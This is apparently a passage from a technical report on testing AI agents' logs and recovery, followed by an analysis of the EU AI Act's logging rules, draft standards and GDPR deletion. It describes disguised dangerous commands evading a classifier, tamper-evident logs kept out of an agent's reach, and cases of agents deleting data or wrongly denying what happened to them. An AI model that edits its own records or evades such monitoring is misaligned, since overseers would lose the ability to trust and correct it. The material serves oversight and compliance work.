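The full system also did not mark an action as complete until it had saved the evidence. When Xu made the save fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. In the migration, such a system would stop rather than continue with a gap in its records, and the company should decide beforehand whether it wants that.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, ran similar tests on five widely used agent frameworks. After Khan killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. In another test, several processes resumed the same paused run at once, and usually every one of them carried out an action that a person had approved only once. Two processes on separate machines also both carried out the action in all ten attempts. Khan fixed this by making each process claim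 the approval in shared storage before acting.

The tester also has to confirm that the planned fault occurred. Xu had to run new trials for lost and delayed responses because the original records didn't show which fault had happened. One of Jing's planted faults stopped working after a code change, so the system seemed worse at refusing actions under faulty conditions when the conditions were actually normal.

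### Replaying the log

A replay test rebuilds the system's state from its log, as in event sourcing, and compares the result with the live state. The rebuilt progress file should list table 87 as "done" whether the replay runs today or next month. The result can change if the program reads the clock, for example to mark any table older than 24 hours as out of date. Stately therefore bars the code that rebuilds the state from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so the harness has to store the time as an event instead.

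Replays can also test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. In one of the paper's six examples, the agent uses an order number as the amount of a refund. To test a new limit on refunds, the engineer replays the model's original request from the recording but runs the refund tool with its new code. The test fails with the old code and passes with the limit in place.

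Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison. Their tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. Most of the other changes made no difference for the one recorded input. A test that replayed everything, including the tool's old output, caught none of the 192 because the changed code never ran.

Full replays gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but the examples used simulated models. Even a perfect replay can't reveal entries that were never written to the log.

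### Planting false entries and false results

The engineer can test the log's protection by copying it, changing "312 rows short" to "0 rows short" in the copy, and running the verification program. Other copies should have a missing entry, a malformed line or a fully recalculated hash chain, and one should be unaltered to test for false alarms. In Xu's trials, verification detected all 89 alterations that the tests could confirm, but none of them when the records had no seals. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs.

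False tool results test the agent's judgement. The engineer could make the database tool report 9,412 rows on both servers when the new one has only 9,100, and see whether the agent marks the table as done. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults like this in 24 multi-step tasks and tested six models over 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck.

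Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Models that reasoned at length before acting detected problems at a rate about nine percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts. A program that validates tool results would be more promising than adding instructions to the prompt.

Other studies also suggest that agents handle faulty tools badly. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed recorded tool responses with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures involved an agent confidently using a wrong result. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), faults, most of them permanent, lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter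 one.

### Comparing the log with the outside system

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's log with an independent record, as Dai and colleagues did with model traffic. For the migration, a program could match deletions in the agent's log with those in the old server's log by table and time. A deletion found only in the server's log was not recorded by the agent, and one found only in the agent's log may have failed.

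Li built this comparison into the test of payments and other actions that an agent might duplicate. A program graded 25,930 runs against a hidden list of everything the simulated services had done. It counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. Comparing final balances would have missed those refunded duplicates.

The outside record may also be out of date. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that "not found" can mean the request failed, is still running, or succeeded but hasn't yet appeared in the search index. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes reconciliation as treating the action's outcome as uncertain until the service provides evidence. In Li's tests, agents duplicated 28 to 31% of unprotected actions when they could look up the result, but only 13% when they couldn't. Agents that couldn't look it up usually asked a human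 operator, who could find out what had happened.

The comparison program needs testing too. In the 200 failures that Trofimov and Novikov sampled, database snapshots confirmed an earlier change in 145 but showed no trace of one in 51. The snapshots covered email, files and payments only partly, so a missing trace didn't prove that nothing had changed. An early version of the program also skipped large tables, so it found no changes in any shopping cart. They discovered this by checking the program against changes they knew had happened.

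### Why a passed test means less for a model

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same input. If Jing's gate denies a request to delete the old exports, it will keep denying that request until somebody changes the code or the rules, so one test is enough for that request.

Engineers can sometimes check every case. Khan wrote a formal model of a system that resumes correctly, with ten tasks and a limited number of crashes and restarts. A program then examined all 7.4 million distinct states that the model could reach and found none that broke the rules. This is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of states, but it applies only to the design within those limits, not to the frameworks that companies use.

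A program can behave consistently and still be wrong. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested their company's program for classifying agents' commands. It gave the same answer both times for all 200 commands they repeated. But when they disguised dangerous commands in eight ways, it recognised 52% of them on average across the eight methods. It never recognised a download followed by a separate command to run the downloaded file. The order in which programs act is also part of the input, which is why Jing's ledger passed every test with one writer and failed with two.

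A tester can't assume that a language model will give the same answer when a request is repeated. Jing asked each of three models about the same cases five times, using the setting meant to minimise randomness. All five answers agreed in only 49 to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect results more than chance does. Liu and colleagues told models how to retry a timed-out request safely by reusing its original key, and in some prompts also displayed an invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original key in 39 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Forty successes with the first label would have been weak evidence of how Luna would perform with the second. A hosted model may also change without notice,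 so a passed test is evidence only of how often one version fails in similar situations.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 such runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact minimum for this claim as 299 runs. After *n* runs without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

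| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Taneja and Weber use the first row to criticise letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Even 300 clean runs may be too few. If the migration agent damages 1% of the tables it copies, a job with 340 tables will damage three or four on average. To be 95% confident that the chance of any damage during the job is below 5%, the company would need about 20,000 clean test copies. If one run fails, the tester can't leave it out, and showing a rate below 1% then takes 473 runs, including the failure.

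The test runs must also resemble real work for these figures to hold. Copying the same small table 300 times provides little evidence about copying a large one with unusual dates. Xu's 1,000 clean runs of the full system used only six cases, and Xu warns against treating them as 1,000 separate situations.

Deliberately creating the conditions that expose a fault is a more efficient way to test for rare failures. Kaur calculates that one well-targeted test can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones, if a flawed system would usually fail it and a sound one would usually pass. Suppose two programs write to the migration log at the same instant only once in 100,000 entries. It would then take about 300,000 entries in ordinary use to have a 95% chance of at least one collision. When two programs wrote continuously to Jing's original ledger, it lost nearly 10% of its records. Assuming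 independent losses, a test with 50 entries under those conditions would have revealed the fault more than 99% of the time.

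## The EU AI Act's logging requirements

The EU's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, will soon require "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for certain decisions about people in the European Union, to record events automatically. Companies that use these systems will have to keep the records for at least six months.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, so an agent's classification depends on its purpose.

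### What Article 12 requires

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which it has changed substantially;
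2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
3. helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For a hiring agent or a credit-scoring program, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

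Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks can keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

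A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Help Net Security still gives. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the amended version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which cites Article 113(c). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

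### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's agent to screen 600 job applications between 1 March and 11 April 2028. The agent reads each CV, emails questions to applicants, scores each applicant and recommends whom to reject. A recruiter confirms or changes each recommendation.

This agent is high-risk because Annex III covers hiring. The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date applies to AI used in employment. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, such as an agent that scores applicants on their experience.

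The Act gives no list of events for hiring, but a sensible log might include these:

| Purpose | Events to log |
|---|---|
| Detecting risks and substantial changes | A CV the agent couldn't read; a rejection that no recruiter confirmed; each compaction and the resulting summary; a new model or scoring rule |
| The vendor's monitoring | Software and model versions; errors; how often recruiters overruled the agent |
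| The employer's monitoring | The documents the agent read; each score and recommendation; emails to applicants; the recruiter's name and decision |

The compaction entry matters because the run lasts six weeks. If the employer tells the agent on the first day to ignore career gaps, and a summary in the third week omits this rule, the agent may start rejecting people who took time off to raise children. Without the summary in the log, an investigator would see that the scores changed but not why.

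The missing confirmation of a rejection is an event under the draft European logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, which explicitly counts an expected change that does not occur. Even when a recruiter does confirm a rejection, that doesn't prove they reviewed it, since a recruiter with 600 cases may approve many of them without reading.

#### Who keeps the log

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls most of the log and has to keep it. The employer has to keep the parts it holds, such as exported scores and the recruiters' decisions in its own hiring software. If the agent runs on the employer's servers, nearly all of this duty falls on the employer. The contract should settle which company stores each part, because otherwise each may assume the other has it. An employer that builds its own screening agent on a general-purpose model is both provider and deployer.

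#### For how long

A program that deleted each entry after exactly six months would delete the first day's entries on 1 September. Those entries contain the scoring criteria and the instruction about career gaps, which an investigator would need to judge the decisions from April. The employer should therefore keep all entries from the run until at least 11 October, six months after the last entry.

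Even six months may be too short. A rejected applicant might learn only after that period that the hiring agent had marked down everyone with a career gap. Where harm is irreversible, the draft European standard would require companies to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The standard defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, so a discriminatory rejection could count as irreversible harm because the job has gone to somebody else. Six months is best treated as a minimum, and the actual period depends on how late complaints can arrive.

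### Why a coding agent usually falls outside

The agent that migrates the customer database doesn't evaluate anyone, and Annex III doesn't list database migration. The agent may cause more damage in nine seconds than a screening agent does in six weeks, but the Act doesn't classify systems by how much data they can delete. Article 12 would not have required logs for Yue's email agent or the agent that deleted PocketOS's volume, even in the EU. It probably would have required them for Luna, the agent that managed a shop, hired staff and dismissed one of them, because Annex III covers decisions about hiring and dismissal.

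AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure is also high-risk, but this category rarely includes coding agents. The July 2026 amendment limits safety components to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A coding agent that only automates office work at an electricity company doesn't meet that definition.

However, a single assignment can change the classification. If a manager gives a coding agent a folder of CVs and tells it to rank the applicants, the company is using a general tool for a high-risk purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The agent's ordinary session logs might not record who reviewed the ranking.

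### Whether the log has to be tamper-evident

Article 12 doesn't prohibit changing the log afterwards or require companies to keep it out of the agent's reach. The word "automatic" excludes a diary that employees write by hand, but perhaps not an account that the agent writes itself. Such an account would be a poor record because an agent can be wrong about what happened to it. Waites's agent, for example, confidently denied that compaction had taken place.

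Help Net Security argues that for logs to serve as evidence, a company must be able to prove that nobody altered them. A regulator may ask for that proof six months later, and if the company cannot provide it, the log's evidential value is "zero". The article recommends a signed, chained log beyond the agent's reach, and its author is building a product that provides one.

"Zero" is too strong, because an editable log can still be convincing if it matches the emails that applicants received or damages the company that kept it. The article also goes too far in claiming that any system built on its principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12, because, as Dai and colleagues showed, a chain can be intact even when the harness omits or invents events.

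The usual argument for not prescribing how logs must be protected is that the Act sets outcomes and leaves the methods to technical standards. Article 12 calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the logs of a system that sorts applications for a summer job may need less protection than those of one that identifies suspects. A law that prescribed hash chains in 2024 could also have tied companies to one technique for many years.

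This is a good reason to leave the technique open, but it doesn't show that protection is optional. A log can't reliably reveal risks if the agent causing them can edit it, so keeping it out of the agent's reach follows almost directly from the stated purposes. Doing so also takes little effort. The case for making any tampering by the employer detectable depends more on the circumstances, and is strongest in a discrimination dispute, where the employer holds the record and has the most to gain from changing it. Sending the latest hash to an outside party would then be worth the small effort.

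### Two unfinished standards

BSI's *AI system logging*, the first proposal for a logging standard, addressed some of these problems. Based on a 2022 draft of the Act, it said security would probably be critical and suggested working with records-management specialists on the evidential value of logs. European Commission observers thought a "blackbox" approach might be enough, in which companies store the data and retrieve it when needed.

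The proposal's subject is now split between two standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. The European prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adds what the AI Act requires. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that this division is deliberate and avoids duplicating technical work.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Logging for AI systems generally | Logging under Article 12 |
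| Latest reported stage | Final draft, by June 2026 | Public enquiry, from 28 May 2026 |
| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

The date for ISO/IEC 24970 may have changed, because the catalogue entry that gives it still lists an earlier stage.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the November 2025 draft of the international standard, would not settle the argument about tampering. It requires an organisation to identify what is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs, but it lists checks for tampering only among the things that logging "can include". The logging component may be part of the AI system or separate from it, so the draft would also permit a log on the agent's own machine.

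Some of the European draft's smaller requirements would help with long runs. The provider has to document what the system does when the log's memory is full, and the order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible. The draft's introduction states that developers can't fully know what to log until the system is running, so the draft includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to record. For example, the employer might discover in the second week that it also needs the agent's discarded emails.

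prEN 18229-1 offers more support for the evidential argument. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to check two things: that the system matched the version on the market, and that it stayed within its intended purpose. An authority can't do this with a log that somebody has secretly rewritten. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Completeness is hard to demonstrate, given Zhao's proof that an agent's own log can't reveal what it omits. A subclause on log protection and privacy is the most likely place for a rule on tampering.

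Authorities will presume that a system built to a published standard meets the corresponding requirements only after the standard is referenced in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and then submits it for reference. The first AI Act standard to be referenced, in October 2026, concerns quality management, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* ("The European Union publishes the first harmonised standard") reports. If CEN publishes the logging standard on 30 May 2027, the Commission will have about six months to review it before the Annex III rules apply.

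CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted a temporary measure to speed up this work. A draft approved at the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the logging standard skips the vote, a request that it require tamper-evidence might come too late for the first edition.

The Act also gives considerable power to the committees that write the standards, because it leaves the means of compliance to them. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

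### The Singapore Consensus

Experts have already been more specific than the law. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out research priorities in AI safety and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles. The third, auditability, requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards.

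The report explicitly includes tamper-evidence and assigns it to deployers, who should protect logs in a way that suits the agent's work. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records consistent.

This advice is stricter and more detailed than Article 12, which applies to every kind of high-risk system and doesn't mention reasoning. For the screening agent, a rejected plan such as "exclude applicants over 50, then check the numbers" could be valuable evidence. But the advice assumes the model writes such plans down and its provider lets customers store them.

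Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. The passages they quote from the OECD, China and the AI Act don't quite support this. Those passages call for traceability, operational logs and automatic recording, but none mentions tampering. The principle is good advice, and future standards may well include it, but it has no legal force, and a company can't treat it as an interpretation of Article 12.

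### Full records and personal data

A complete log of the screening run would contain 600 CVs, the applicants' emails and the agent's comments on them. It could include health information, for example if an applicant explained a career gap by describing an illness. Google's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite, warns that such logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Suppose an applicant the employer rejected on 3 March asks in April for all her data to be deleted. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to delete data that it is legally required to keep, which would cover the required logs. But the AI Act's six-month minimum is also subject to data protection law. The employer would have a good case for keeping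 the score and the reason for it until October, but a weak case for keeping three extra copies of her CV.

The employer can avoid part of the conflict by logging less. An entry can refer to "application 214, CV version 2" and leave the CV in the applicant database. But once the employer deletes the CV, nobody can check what the agent read, so the CV has to stay available for as long as the log may be needed.

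Access can also be limited to what each investigator needs. The recruiters need names and decisions, while the vendor can usually find a software fault from versions and error messages. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 says that an organisation should set rules for who can read, write or delete logs. Outside recipients may have access only if they can store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

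#### Deleting data from an append-only log

Deletion seems impossible if nobody may change or remove an entry. Agent Flight Recorder's separation of encrypted events from their hashes suggests a solution:

1. When application 214 arrives, the harness creates a random encryption key for that applicant.
2. It encrypts the personal part of each event with this key and puts the result in separate storage. The append-only log receives only the hash of the encrypted text, the time, the version of the scoring rules and the number 214.
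3. When the retention period ends, a program destroys the key and the encrypted text.
4. The program appends an entry recording the deletion and the reason for it.

The hash chain remains valid. An auditor can still see that the agent processed application 214 on 3 March, and under which version of the rules, but can no longer read what the agent wrote about the applicant.

The harness should hash the encrypted text, not the original. A sentence like "Application 214: rejected, career gap" is easy to guess, and anyone could hash the guess and compare it with the log. The number 214 can also identify the applicant as long as the employer keeps a list matching numbers to names, so that list needs a deletion date too.

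Backups complicate the third step. If a copy of the key is on write-once storage, the employer's deletion doesn't take effect until that copy expires. If there is no copy, a disk failure could destroy the evidence in the second week. A reasonable compromise is to back up the keys separately and keep each backup for only a few weeks, so the last copy disappears soon after the original.

The employer also needs a way to suspend deletion when an applicant complains, since the program would otherwise destroy the evidence on schedule. The agent should have no access to the keys, because it could make its own record unreadable by destroying one, without altering any entry in the log.
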